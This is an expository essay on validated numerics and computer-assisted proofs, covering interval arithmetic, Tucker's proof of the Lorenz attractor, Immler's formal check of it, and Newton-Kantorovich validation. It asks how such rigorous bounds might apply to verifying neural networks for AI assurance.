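# Computer-assisted proofs and rigorous numerics as a model for AI assurance

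## What is rigorous numerics, and what would it mean to assure an AI system with it?

Rigorous numerics, or validated computation, is the branch of numerical mathematics in which a program returns a range that provably contains the exact answer, rather than a single approximate number. This range can therefore serve as a step in a mathematical proof, and mathematicians call a proof that needs at least one such step a computer-assisted proof. A well-known example concerns the Lorenz equations, a crude model of the atmosphere from 1963. Simulations had long suggested that their solutions gather on a chaotic attractor, and Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale’s 14th Problem*, proved that the attractor exists.

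The modern field began with Ramon Moore, whose 1962 doctoral thesis and 1966 book turned arithmetic on ranges of numbers into a general method for bounding the errors of a computation. Rump (2010) credits Sunaga with having the idea first. Sunaga worked out much of the theory in a 1956 master's thesis in Tokyo, but he published it in Japanese in an obscure journal, where few people noticed it.

In engineering, assurance is evidence that a system will behave as required. For AI systems, most of that evidence comes from running the system on many test inputs and looking at the results. But a trained neural network is a numerical computation, so we can also look for bounds that cover all of its outputs.

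### Sampling and enclosing

A simulation or a test evaluates a function at chosen points and leaves the points in between to conjecture. Tucker (2005), in *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians*, gives a function on which this goes wrong:

f(x) = 1 − 2·exp(−ρ²(x − ½)²)

The number ρ sets the width of a dip around x = ½. The function equals −1 at the bottom of the dip for every ρ, and when ρ is large it is very close to +1 almost everywhere else. For ρ = 1,000,000, the function is negative only on a stretch about 0.0000017 wide. A million random points between −5 and 5 have about an 85% chance of all missing it. Seeing a million values near +1 would therefore be good reason to think negative values are rare, but no reason to think there are none.

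An enclosure is a computed set that provably contains every value the function takes over a range of inputs. If the enclosure over a range excludes zero, the function has no zero there. Tucker's program repeatedly halves the range from −5 to 5 and discards each piece whose enclosure excludes zero. For ρ = 1,000,000, two intervals remain, one on either side of ½ and each narrower than 10⁻¹⁰. Any zero of the function between −5 and 5 lies in one of them.

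The sampled values themselves can also be wrong, because computers round. In the 1980s Rump constructed an arithmetic expression that an IBM mainframe evaluated as 1.1726 in single, double and extended precision, or roughly 8, 17 and 34 decimal digits. The true value is −0.8274. Most of the expression adds up to exactly −2 after very large terms cancel, but at all three precisions the rounded terms happened to cancel to 0. Repeating the calculation with more digits, though a sensible check, would have made someone more confident in the wrong answer.

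*The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis* (Rychlik, 2026) gives an example of a numerical error that computing with more digits would not have fixed. It uses Heun's method, a textbook scheme that advances time in small steps, to simulate a pair of differential equations for which zero is a stable state of rest. Starting from (1, 1) with a step of 0.1, the simulated solution never comes to rest. It cycles forever among four points, although the equations have no such cycle. The error arises because a step of that length should shrink one of the two variables to about a twentieth of its size near zero, but the scheme multiplies it by 2.5.

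A rigorous treatment has to bound all of these errors for whole sets of inputs. *CAPD::DynSys* (Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that takes a set of starting states and returns, in one run, a set containing every state they can lead to. The paper describes this as essential, because theorems about such systems usually make assumptions about sets and a single trajectory seldom proves anything of interest. *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (Gómez-Serrano, 2018) divides the typical proof into two steps. A mathematician first reduces the theorem to a list of conditions, usually strict inequalities, that together imply it. A computer then checks the conditions rigorously.

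### Interval arithmetic

The basic tool for that second step is interval arithmetic, which is arithmetic on ranges of numbers. Write [a, b] for all numbers from a to b. Then

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] = [the smallest of ac, ad, bc and bd, the largest of the same four]

Subtraction pairs opposite endpoints because the smallest possible difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second one. Multiplication requires all four products of the endpoints because signs may differ. For example, [−1, 2] × [3, 4] is [−4, 8]. For a single operation, each rule gives exactly the set of possible results.

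Computers store only finitely many numbers, and 0.1 and ⅓ are not among them. With directed rounding, a program rounds each lower bound down to the next number the machine can store and each upper bound up, so rounding can widen an interval but never exclude the true value. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985, which nearly all processors follow, provides both rounding directions. The loss of accuracy is usually small. Kapela and colleagues obtain an interval about 10⁻¹⁴ wide for sin²(x)·eˣ + 2x·cos(x) at x = 0.75. However, Rump points out that a programmer who types 0.1 and then converts it to an interval gets an interval that doesn't contain 0.1, because the machine has already replaced 0.1 with the nearest number it can store.

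Suppose a formula defines a function f. Replacing every number in the formula with an interval, and every operation with its interval version, gives a function F that takes an interval and returns an interval. F is called the natural interval extension of f. It is inclusion monotonic, meaning that if an interval X lies inside an interval Y, then F(X) lies inside F(Y). This holds for any chain of operations because it holds for each one. When X is a single point x, F(X) is just f(x), so f(x) lies inside F(Y) for every x in Y. One evaluation of F therefore bounds f at all of the infinitely many points in Y. Tucker states this result, on which the rest of the subject depends, as the fundamental theorem of interval analysis.

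### Overestimation, and what to do about it

The theorem guarantees that F(X) is large enough. It may be much too large. Take f(x) = x(1 − x) on [0, 1]. The function rises from 0 to 0.25 at x = ½ and falls back to 0, so its true range is [0, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic gives

[0, 1] × (1 − [0, 1]) = [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1].

The upper bound of 1 would require x and 1 − x both to equal 1, which is impossible. The multiplication rule still produces this bound because it uses only the two intervals, not the fact that both came from the same x. This is called the dependency problem, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it varied independently. The simplest example is x − x, which evaluates to [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1] even though it always equals 0.

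Subdivision is the remedy that always applies. Here we cut [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and evaluate F on each. The pieces from 0 to 0.5 give the figures below, and those from 0.5 to 1 give the same figures in reverse order.

| Piece | Computed enclosure | True range |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.09] |
| [0.1, 0.2] | [0.08, 0.18] | [0.09, 0.16] |
| [0.2, 0.3] | [0.14, 0.24] | [0.16, 0.21] |
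| [0.3, 0.4] | [0.18, 0.28] | [0.21, 0.24] |
| [0.4, 0.5] | [0.20, 0.30] | [0.24, 0.25] |

No upper bound exceeds 0.3 (outward rounding might add something in the sixteenth decimal place), and the pieces together cover [0, 1]. This proves that x(1 − x) stays below 0.35 there. Evaluating the function at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on takes about as much computation and gives the correct maximum, 0.25, but proves nothing about the values between those points.

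The narrower the piece, the less two copies of x can differ. With an even number n of equal pieces, the upper bound in this example is 0.25 + 1/(2n), so a hundred pieces give 0.255. Tucker's account includes the general theorem that the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the widest piece, provided that every part of the formula has bounded slope.

The other remedy is to rewrite the formula. x(1 − x) equals ¼ − (x − ½)², where x occurs only once, and evaluating this second form once in interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.25]. Rump states that a formula yields its exact range, apart from rounding, if each variable occurs in it only once, but he knows of no general recipe for finding the best form. Gómez-Serrano shows how much the choice can matter by writing 1 − x² on [−1, 1] in three equivalent ways, which give [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 4].

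A middle way is to keep some record of where each quantity came from. In affine arithmetic, a program stores a quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so x − x cancels to 0. With the multiplication rule in Rump and Kashiwagi's *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, the computed range of x(1 − x) over [0, 1] is [0, 0.5], which is twice as wide as the true range and half as wide as the range plain interval arithmetic gives.

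Overestimates compound in longer calculations. One of Rump's examples is a function on [0, 4] that never exceeds 6.72. Its formula contains a hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially, and x occurs three times in the sine's argument. Because of dependency, the computed upper bound for the argument is 32, although its true maximum is about 2.7, and the computed upper bound for the whole function is about 4 × 10¹³. Repeatedly halving the interval, and testing for pieces on which the function only rises or only falls, lowers the bound to 6.83 after 159 evaluations. Rump's rule of thumb is that a method that works with ordinary numbers will probably fail if they are simply replaced with intervals. He blames such misuse for the poor reputation that interval arithmetic acquired, and recommends designing the algorithm around intervals from the start.

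### The wrapping effect

With two or more variables, overestimation also comes from the shape of the bounds. A pair of intervals describes a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Most operations turn or bend that rectangle, so the new rectangle that encloses the result also contains points outside it.

If a square with upright sides is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square and has twice its area. If the program stores only the box, the next turn acts on the whole box, including the four corners outside the turned square, and the new box is again √2 times as wide as the last. Eight turns of 45 degrees bring the true square back to where it started, but the computed box is by then (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the square and has 256 times its area.

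This is the wrapping effect, which Moore described in 1965. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, distinguish it from the dependency problem. In the formula for the turn, each new coordinate uses each old one only once, so both computed intervals are exact. The overestimate comes entirely from enclosing a tilted shape in an upright box. The effect is especially harmful in calculations with many steps, because each step starts with the excess from the previous one. Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, warns that when an algorithm follows a differential equation without accounting for the effect, the overestimate grows exponentially from one time step to the next.

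Splitting boxes helps here too, but the number of boxes can grow quickly. Rychlik's program splits every box wider than 0.1, and in following one small square of starting points it held 512 boxes after the first step and 9,752 after the fourth. A solution for the turning square that needs less computation is to store the rotation and the original box separately and never multiply them out. Each further turn then changes only the rotation.

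### A trained network as a function to enclose

After training, a neural network is an explicit function f that turns one list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another list f(x), such as a score for each possible label. In a common design, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of fixed weights, adds fixed constants, and replaces every negative result with zero. The formula may contain billions of weights, but each operation in it has an interval version. We can therefore start with a box of inputs and compute bounds layer by layer until we reach the output, which is called bound propagation. Overestimation occurs here too. In ordinarily trained networks, the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers, which *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) identifies as the wrapping effect.

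The question to settle has the same form as the claim about x(1 − x):

For all x in X, does f(x) satisfy the property P?

In the small example X was [0, 1] and P was "less than 0.35". For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph of a cat by at most one per cent in each pixel, and P might require the score for "cat" to exceed every other score. Together X and P make up the specification, which states precisely what the system has to satisfy and for which inputs. A proof establishes only that the system meets the specification, so it doesn't cover a photograph outside X or show that the animal in the original photograph was a cat. The choice of f matters as much. Rychlik's interval computation is about the simulated steps, so a proof that the simulation cycles for ever would not rule out the true solution coming to rest.

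A program that tries to answer such questions is a verifier. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. A program that always answered "undecided" would be sound but useless. Interval evaluation with subdivision is sound but not complete. For example, it cannot prove that x(1 − x) is at most 0.25 on [0, 1], although this is true. However finely the program divides the interval, its upper bound on the piece containing ½ stays slightly above 0.25, so it never finishes. The rewritten formula settles the question at once in exact arithmetic, but such a formula won't always be available. Rump regards this as typical of verification methods, where the theorem follows if the computed conditions hold, but "nothing can be said" if they fail. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the property is false. Refuting the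 property requires a counterexample, a single x in X at which P fails, and ordinary sampling is often a good way to find one.

Outward rounding makes the arithmetic rigorous, but the whole program has to be sound. The code that Rychlik prints counts a box as captured by the four-point cycle when its left edge and the midpoint of its height are close enough to one of the four points, even though other parts of the box may be further away. Because this test is not rigorous, the run as printed is good evidence for his claim about the simulation but not a proof.

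This approach appeals to people who worry about AI systems because a proof covers every input in X, including those that nobody thought to try and those that an attacker would look for. A test set can't cover a noticeable fraction of the inputs even for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms with 256 shades per pixel. The verifier also has the exact function, because the weights are on file, whereas an engineer has to guess at the function for a bridge and a meteorologist for the weather. Mathematicians already hold themselves to the standard of proof. As Rump remarks, nobody would accept Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, on the basis of trillions of successful trials. But testing works on a system of any size, and a person can judge an answer to be harmful without first defining harm in mathematical terms. A proof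 needs that definition, and it needs bounds tight enough to be useful, which are hard to get when cutting each of d inputs into ten pieces produces 10ᵈ boxes.

The Lorenz equations have three variables, and mathematicians had agreed on what to prove about them, whereas an AI system may have millions of inputs, and "safe" has not yet been defined precisely enough to serve as the property P. How far can rigorous bounds be applied to such systems, and when they do establish a property, how much does that strengthen the case that the system is safe to use?

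## How was the Lorenz attractor proved to exist?

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of convection in which three quantities change over time:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Mathematicians call 10, 8/3 and 28 the classical parameters. The state of the model is a point (x, y, z) in space, and the equations give that point's velocity. The velocity is zero at the origin and at two other points, (√72, √72, 27) and (−√72, −√72, 27). All three are unstable, so trajectories don't normally settle there. In a simulation, the moving point circles one of the outer two for a few turns, crosses over to circle the other, and keeps switching between them with no visible pattern in the number of turns.

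Lorenz found that two trajectories with almost the same starting point soon take quite different courses, which later became famous as the butterfly effect. Yet the trajectories all trace out the same two-winged figure. This figure was conjectured to be a strange attractor, which Tucker defines in three steps. A set is attracting if every trajectory that starts close enough to it approaches it. An attracting set is an attractor if a single trajectory inside it comes arbitrarily close to all of its points, which rules out sets that contain a smaller attractor. An attractor is strange if, for almost all pairs of starting points in the surrounding region, the two trajectories are at some time at least a certain fixed distance apart.

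### Why simulation could not settle the question

Rounding errors grow just as differences between starting points do. At the usual precision of 16 digits, a simulated trajectory no longer follows the true one after about 50 units of time. Computing with 420 digits extends this limit to about 1,000 units, but the conjecture is about all future time. A long simulation also cannot rule out a stable cycle, because a trajectory might look irregular for as long as anyone follows it and still be approaching a loop that repeats forever.

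It was also hard to derive anything about the attractor from the equations by hand. In the 1970s John Guckenheimer and Robert Williams therefore studied a geometric model, a flow that they defined to have the properties seen in simulations. Trajectories in the model keep returning to a square, and the square consists of curves whose points all share the same long-term future. Shrinking each curve to a point leaves a function f from [−1, 1] to itself, which jumps at 0 and has a slope above √2 everywhere else. A simple function of this kind is

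f(x) = 1.8x − 1 for x > 0, and f(x) = 1.8x + 1 for x < 0.

Applying it ten times to 0.500 and 0.501 gives about 0.136 and 0.493, so a gap of 0.001 grows to 0.357. Mathematicians could prove that the geometric model is chaotic, but not that the Lorenz equations behave like it. In 1998 Stephen Smale made this question the 14th of his 18 problems for the coming century.

Earlier work had given partial answers. In 1989 Clark Robinson and Marek Rychlik constructed differential equations that do have such an attractor, but their equations needed cubic terms, which Lorenz's lack. Computer-assisted proofs in the 1990s, including one by Konstantin Mischaikow and Marian Mrozek, found chaotic trajectories in the Lorenz equations themselves. However, those trajectories attract nothing around them, and a random starting point has zero probability of lying on one.

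### From all future time to one return

Tucker's proof grew out of his doctoral thesis at Uppsala. He begins by replacing x and y with two combinations of them, here called u and v, which turns the equations into

du/dt = 11.8u − 0.29(u + v)z

dv/dt = −22.8v + 0.29(u + v)z

dz/dt = −2.67z + (u + v)(2.2u − 1.3v)

with the coefficients rounded. Close to the origin the products are negligible, so u grows while v and z shrink.

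He then considers only the moments at which a trajectory passes downwards through the horizontal plane z = 27, the height of the two outer rest points. The return map R takes a point of this plane to the next point at which its trajectory comes down through the plane. This replaces a continuous motion in three dimensions with repeated application of a map in two. R has no value on one line, which we can call the dividing line, because trajectories from there run into the origin and never come back. Tucker proves three things about R:

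- There is a region N of the plane such that R takes every point of N, except those on the dividing line, back into N.
- Each point of N has a cone, meaning a range of directions, which the derivative of R maps strictly inside the cone at the next point.
- Repeated returns stretch small displacements in these directions exponentially. After n returns their length has grown by a factor of at least Cλⁿ, for some C > 0 and λ > 1.

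The first two conditions concern a single return, and the third follows from bounds on at most a few dozen returns. If R maps N into itself, every later return also starts in N, so the same bounds apply and it doesn't have to be computed separately.

In *The Lorenz attractor exists*, slides for a later talk, Tucker (2013) calls these open conditions and "perfect for interval methods". The computer checks strict inequalities, which still hold if every quantity in them changes slightly, so there is room for overestimation. There was no such room in the claim that x(1 − x) is at most 0.25 on [0, 1].

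### The trapping region

Tucker's program finds the region N as it runs. It lays a grid of squares, each 1/128 wide, over the plane and starts from one of them. It computes an enclosure of all the points to which that square can return, and adds every grid square that the enclosure touches to a list. It then does the same for each square on the list. If the list stops growing, every square on it returns to squares already listed, and the union of the listed squares is a trapping region.

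If the enclosures had been too loose, the list would have kept growing even if the conjecture was true, but it stopped at 7,260 squares. The equations stay the same when x and y both change sign, so a mirror image of these squares gives the other half of N without further computation.

To enclose the return of a square, the program moves the square through a series of closely spaced intermediate planes, each perpendicular to the coordinate direction in which the flow is fastest. For each move, it chooses a trial box around the trajectories and evaluates the equations over the whole box in interval arithmetic. This bounds the velocity, and therefore the crossing time and the sideways drift. If the trajectories might leave the box through a side, the program takes a shorter step.

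A direct version of this method has a serious flaw. Its intervals can never get narrower, even when the exact solutions move closer together, because each step adds two intervals, and adding intervals adds their widths. This happens even with one variable. For example, if dx/dt = −x and x starts anywhere in [1, 2], the exact solutions fill the narrower interval [0.905, 1.810] after 0.1 units of time. During this step x stays within [0.8, 2], so its velocity lies between −2 and −0.8. Adding 0.1 times that range to [1, 2] gives [0.8, 1.92], which is wider than [1, 2].

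Tucker solves this by following the extreme points separately. In the example, solutions never overtake one another, so enclosing the solutions that start at 1 and 2 is enough. They end in [0.9, 0.91] and [1.8, 1.82]. All the others lie between them, so the new enclosure is [0.9, 1.82], which has shrunk almost as much as the true set. In the Lorenz program, the corners of a rectangle replace the two endpoints. The program checks at each step that the corners give the extremes, and follows a whole edge where they might not.

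The flow also turns and stretches the rectangles, so the wrapping effect would soon spread the stretching into every direction. To limit this, the program cuts up any rectangle that grows beyond a set size and follows the pieces separately. The pull towards the attractor makes the pieces overlap, and their union remains a thin strip. (Reachability tools for neural controllers have the same problem, and some use curved enclosures called Taylor models to reduce it.)

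### Cones and expansion

A trapping region contains an attracting set, but that set could be a single stable cycle. To exclude this, Tucker has to show that neighbouring trajectories separate.

The derivative of R gives the length and direction, after one return, of a very short arrow from one point of N to a neighbour. The program encloses this derivative by following nine additional equations along with the original three. Arrows in most directions end up pointing roughly along the attractor, but nobody knows the limiting direction exactly. The program therefore gives each square a cone that includes all directions between two angles. When a square returns, the program checks that its cone now fits inside the cone of every square that the enclosure touches. If one of those cones is too narrow, the program widens it and recomputes that square. To avoid repeating this too often, it makes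 new cones at least 5 degrees wide and wider than necessary.

For each square the program also records a lower bound on how much arrows in the cone grow during one return. In the geometric model they grow on every return, but Tucker was surprised to find regions in the Lorenz equations where they shrink in every direction. In the worst case his bound allows them to shrink to 12% of their former length. The shrinking happens in the outermost parts of the attractor, where the attractor runs almost parallel to the direction of strongest contraction. Tucker notes that if the parameter 28 were slightly larger, the two directions would apparently coincide somewhere, and the argument for a robust attractor would fail.

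The proof still works because trajectories reach the worst of these regions just after passing close to the origin, where arrows grow enormously. A separate program computes the combined growth over several returns. It divides every trajectory into stretches of at most 31 returns and shows that arrows grow by a factor of more than 2.79 over each stretch, except possibly the first. That is an average of at least 3.3% per return, a crude bound but enough for exponential growth.

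The factor has to exceed 2 because of the dividing line. Points on opposite sides of the line leave the origin in opposite directions, so a short segment lying across it breaks in two, and the longer piece may have only half the original length. If that piece more than doubles before the next break, the longest piece grows from one break to the next until it extends across a part of N that every trajectory has to visit. With a smaller factor, repeated breaks could leave shorter and shorter pieces.

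### The cube around the origin

Squares that touch the dividing line contain points whose trajectories take arbitrarily long to pass the origin, so a program that advances in steps would never finish with them. Tucker therefore stops the numerical computation when a rectangle enters the top of a cube that extends from −0.1 to 0.1 in each direction. He then calculates by hand where the rectangle comes out.

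If the products in the equations were absent, this would be easy. A trajectory entering through the top at a small positive u would leave through the side after ln(0.1/u)/11.8 units of time, at height

0.1 × (u/0.1)^0.225.

The time becomes infinite as u approaches 0, but the height simply approaches 0, so the formula can handle a whole rectangle at once.

The products are present, however. A method that goes back to Henri Poincaré removes such terms by a slight change of coordinates, which it builds up as a power series. To remove a term uᵃvᵇzᶜ from one of the equations, we divide by

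11.8a − 22.8b − 2.67c − λ,

where λ is 11.8, −22.8 or −2.67, depending on the equation. Some of these divisors are very close to zero, and then the coefficients of the series become very large. Worse, there are parameters arbitrarily near the classical ones for which some divisor is exactly zero. A proof that removed every term would break down at those parameters, so it could not show that the attractor is robust.

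Tucker removes only terms that contain fewer than ten factors of u or fewer than ten factors of v and z together. Each remaining term has at least twenty factors, and u, v and z are all small inside the cube, so he can prove that these terms change the growth rate of u by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even this part of the proof needed a computer. One program used interval arithmetic to bound 19,386 divisors away from zero, the smallest being about 0.011, and another bounded the first 186,576 coefficients of the series. An induction argument covers the infinitely many coefficients after those.

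The main program can now apply the simple formulas. It enlarges each rectangle slightly when the rectangle enters the cube and again when it leaves, to allow for the change of coordinates. It also splits any rectangle that straddles the boundary between the two exits. The numerical computation then resumes outside the cube.

### From the checks to the attractor

The rest of the proof is general theory. The trapping region guarantees an attracting set. Given the cones and the fact that the flow shrinks volumes, existing theorems show that N consists of curves whose points share the same future. As in the geometric model, shrinking each curve to a point gives a function on an interval. Tucker's function doesn't stretch at every step as the model's does, but the argument about broken segments shows that every short interval still eventually spreads over the whole range. One trajectory therefore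 comes arbitrarily close to every point of the attracting set, so the set is an attractor, and it is strange because the arrows grow.

The theorem also establishes that the attractor is robust, meaning that a strange attractor still exists if the parameters change slightly. This follows from the strict inequalities, but the theorem includes no bound on the size of the change. Under the theorem, long-run averages, such as the average value of z, are also the same for almost every starting point near the attractor.

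People reduced a question about infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time to a finite list of inequalities. They also had to handle the region near the origin, where the computer could not track the trajectories. The program only had to bound the returns of 7,260 squares, with their cones and growth factors, and the constants in the analysis near the origin, so it did not need to represent an attractor or chaos.

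### What made the proof possible

The main computation took about 100 hours on 20 Sun workstations. It was feasible partly because there are only three variables, so the region to cover with squares is two-dimensional. A fourth variable would make the region three-dimensional, and a grid of the same fineness and extent would have 1,536 times as many cells. Tucker's method for following rectangles extends to any dimension, but he developed his method for cones only for the two-dimensional case.

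It also helped that the flow shrinks volumes by a factor of almost a million per unit of time, which makes the attractor extremely thin. The squares in N cover only about 0.6% of the 12-by-12 part of the plane that contains them. Without this contraction, the split rectangles would have overlapped less, and the program would have had many more to follow.

The equations are also short and exactly known, and their only nonlinear terms are products of two variables, which made the estimates near the origin manageable. The result holds only near the classical parameters. Pinsky's *Analytical study of the Lorenz system* relates the equations to the geometric model for a different set of parameters without relying on numerical computation, and describes the general case as still open. The theorem's relevance to real weather depends on how well the three equations describe the atmosphere, which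 the proof does not address.

### Checking the program

A program with a coding mistake can lose part of a set and still report success. Tucker acknowledges on his website that code of this size is difficult to verify, and he published the code with the list of squares. He added a smaller program that fills each square with many sample points, follows them by an ordinary numerical method and compares the results with the rigorous enclosures. This can reveal an enclosure that is too small, but it can't prove that all of them are large enough. Ekola independently computed the same kind of data with different numerical methods in a 2005 doctoral thesis, *A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems*.

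Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his own programs, according to *A Verified Enclosure for the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2015). Fabian Immler set out to remove this source of doubt with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof). He wrote a solver for differential equations and proved in Isabelle that every set it returns contains the true solutions. His first attempt confirmed only a trapping region, made up of 14,816 squares. It ran on 1,024 processor cores of a supercomputer and used about 7,000 hours of computing time.

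Immler (2018) added the cones and growth factors in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*. By then the solver took about three hours for a computation like the first one, mainly because it split sets less often and used fewer intermediate planes. The full check took about 132 hours of processor time, or six and a half hours on a machine with 22 cores. Tucker's program took about 30 hours on a more recent computer, so the verified solver was less than five times as slow.

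Immler started from Tucker's published list, so he did not have to search for a trapping region. He merged the list's entries into 400 larger pieces, loosened some of the bounds and checked the result. The list served as a certificate, which is recorded data that lets someone else check a claim without trusting the program that produced the data. Immler's region did not have to match Tucker's exactly, because any region that passes the checks will do.

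His verification covers the large computation but not the whole theorem:

| Part of the proof | Status in Immler's work |
|---|---|
| Returns of all squares stay in the trapping region | Formally proved, given the assumption about the cube |
| Cones map into cones, with the stated growth per return | Formally proved, given the same assumption |
| Passage through the cube around the origin | Assumed |
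| Growth over many returns is large enough | Checked by an unverified program |
| Theory leading from these facts to a strange attractor | Not formalised |

The assumption about the cube is that trajectories entering through a certain thin rectangle on the top come out through one of two given boxes, pointing in given ranges of directions. Immler took these bounds from Tucker's analysis and estimates that formalising the analysis would mean working through more than 24 pages of the original article. Even without that analysis, Immler's formal development has more than 40,000 lines, whereas the program it checked, Tucker's solver, has 3,800, plus a library for interval arithmetic of about 8,900. Less than a tenth of Immler's lines are specific to the Lorenz equations, so the rest can be used for other problems.

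Some software still has to be trusted without proof. Isabelle translates the verified solver into another programming language before running it, and neither that translation nor the compiler has a formal proof of correctness. Both are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold.

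## How can an approximate solution, even one found by a neural network, be turned into a proof?

Tucker had to bound the trajectories from every point of a region, but many other problems in analysis concern a single object, such as a wave that keeps its shape as it travels. Ordinary numerical methods can often approximate that object to many digits, but the approximation doesn't satisfy the equation exactly, so it doesn't prove that a solution exists. A validation theorem guarantees an exact solution near an approximate one if certain inequalities hold, and a computer can check those inequalities with interval arithmetic.

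### Why a small residual is not enough

The residual of an approximation is what remains when we substitute it into the equation. For x² − 2 = 0 and the approximation 1.4, the residual is 1.4² − 2 = −0.04. An exact solution has a residual of zero, but a small residual doesn't guarantee that an exact solution is close by, or even that one exists. For x² + 0.0001 = 0, the approximation x = 0 has a residual of only 0.0001, but the equation has no real solution. For 0.0001(x − 100) = 0, the same approximation has a residual of −0.01, but the only solution is 100 away.

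In both examples the left-hand side barely changes as x moves away from 0. The slope in the second example is 0.0001, so removing a residual of 0.01 takes a step of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. In the first example the slope at 0 is zero, so the same division is impossible. A validation theorem therefore needs bounds on both the residual and the inverse of the slope.

### A worked example

Newton's method improves an approximation by subtracting the residual divided by the slope. For f(x) = x² − 2, the slope at 1.4 is 2.8. Keeping that slope fixed gives the map

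T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.8.

T leaves x unchanged exactly when x² = 2, so the roots of f are the fixed points of T. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, T has exactly one fixed point in an interval if it maps the interval into itself and shrinks the distance between any two points in the interval by at least some fixed factor.

Take the interval of all points within r of 1.4. T moves 1.4 itself by 0.04/2.8, or about 0.0143. The slope of T is 1 − x/1.4, whose size on this interval is at most r/1.4. Every point of the interval therefore lands within 0.0143 + (r/1.4) × r of 1.4, and it stays in the interval if

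0.0143 + r²/1.4 ≤ r.

For r = 0.02 the left-hand side is 0.0146, so the inequality holds. T also shrinks all distances because its slope is far below 1. Therefore, f has exactly one root in [1.38, 1.42].

Other radii work too. Moving everything to one side gives the radii polynomial r²/1.4 − r + 0.0143, which is negative for every r from 0.0145 to 1.385. The smallest radius gives the best error bound, placing the root within 0.0145 of 1.4. The largest gives the widest region where the method rules out a second root, from 0.02 to 2.78.

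A worse starting point can make the method fail. At x = 1 the slope is 2, the first step is 0.5, and the radii polynomial becomes r² − r + 0.5. This polynomial is never negative, so the theorem gives no information about the root, even though it is only 0.41 away.

Evaluating T over [1.38, 1.42] in plain interval arithmetic gives about [1.374, 1.454], which doesn't fit inside [1.38, 1.42], although the true range is only about [1.4141, 1.4143]. This is the dependency problem again, because x occurs twice in the formula for T. Using the derivative avoids the problem in practice, because x occurs only once in its formula.

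The general version, which bears the names of Newton and Leonid Kantorovich, covers equations F(x) = 0 in which x may be a long list of numbers or a function. We choose an approximate solution x̄ and a linear map A that roughly inverts the derivative of F at x̄. We then compute two bounds:

- Y is at least the size of A·F(x̄), which is the first step.
- Z(r) is at least the size of 1 − A·F′(x) for every x within r of x̄.

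If Y + Z(r)·r ≤ r and Z(r) < 1 for some r, then exactly one solution lies within r of x̄, provided that A sends no nonzero residual to zero. A poor choice of x̄ or A can make the inequality fail but can't lead to a false conclusion, so it doesn't matter how they were found.

### Infinitely many unknowns

In a differential equation the unknown is a function, which amounts to infinitely many numbers. For example, a smooth function that repeats every 2π and is symmetric about 0 is a sum

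u(x) = a₀ + a₁ cos x + a₂ cos 2x + …

and finding u means finding every coefficient. No computer can store them all, but a validation theorem can still cover them. Consider

u − u″ = u² + 0.2 cos x,

where u″ is the second derivative. The second derivative of cos kx is −k² cos kx, so the left-hand side multiplies the coefficient aₖ by 1 + k². If we ignore u², the solution is ū = 0.1 cos x. The part that we ignored is ū² = 0.005 + 0.005 cos 2x.

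Dividing each coefficient of this by 1 + k² gives the first correction, 0.005 + 0.001 cos 2x. We can measure a function by adding up the sizes of its coefficients, and then the correction has size 0.006. Now let T(u) be the result of dividing each coefficient of u² + 0.2 cos x by 1 + k², so that the fixed points of T solve the equation. Take two functions u and v within r of ū. Since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v), and the division never enlarges anything, T(u) and T(v) differ by at most 2(0.1 + r) times as much as u and v do. The condition is then

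0.006 + 2(0.1 + r)r ≤ r.

At r = 0.01 the left-hand side is 0.0082, so the condition holds. The equation therefore has an exact solution that differs from 0.1 cos x by at most 0.01 at every x.

If the forcing term were larger than 0.2 cos x, the low coefficients would affect one another too strongly for this simple division. A computer would then find an approximation with coefficients up to, say, k = 20, and invert a 21-by-21 matrix for them. The simple division still works for the remaining coefficients, called the tail, because it divides them by at least 1 + 21² = 442. If the coefficients of ū add up to 5, the terms that the division leaves out have strength at most 2 × 5 = 10 before dividing and 10/442, or about 0.023, afterwards. This one bound covers all the infinitely many coefficients in the tail. The residual has only finitely many coefficients, since squaring a sum that ends at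 k = 20 gives one that ends at k = 40.

The argument depends on the tail mattering less as k grows, which the second derivative guarantees here. The pixels of an image have no such order of importance, so a proof about an image classifier can't cover most of them with a single short argument.

### A singularity in the Euler equations

The Euler equations describe a fluid without internal friction. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or blow up, meaning its velocity gradients become infinite after a finite time. In 2014 Guo Luo and Thomas Hou simulated a flow in a cylinder that appeared to blow up at the wall. A simulation can approach the moment of blow-up but can't reach it, because the structure eventually becomes too small for any grid to resolve.

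Jiajie Chen and Hou then proved that blow-up does happen there. They showed that some smooth flows of finite energy in the cylinder become singular in finite time. *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations* (2022) contains the analysis, and a second part with the same title (Chen and Hou, 2023) contains the rigorous numerics.

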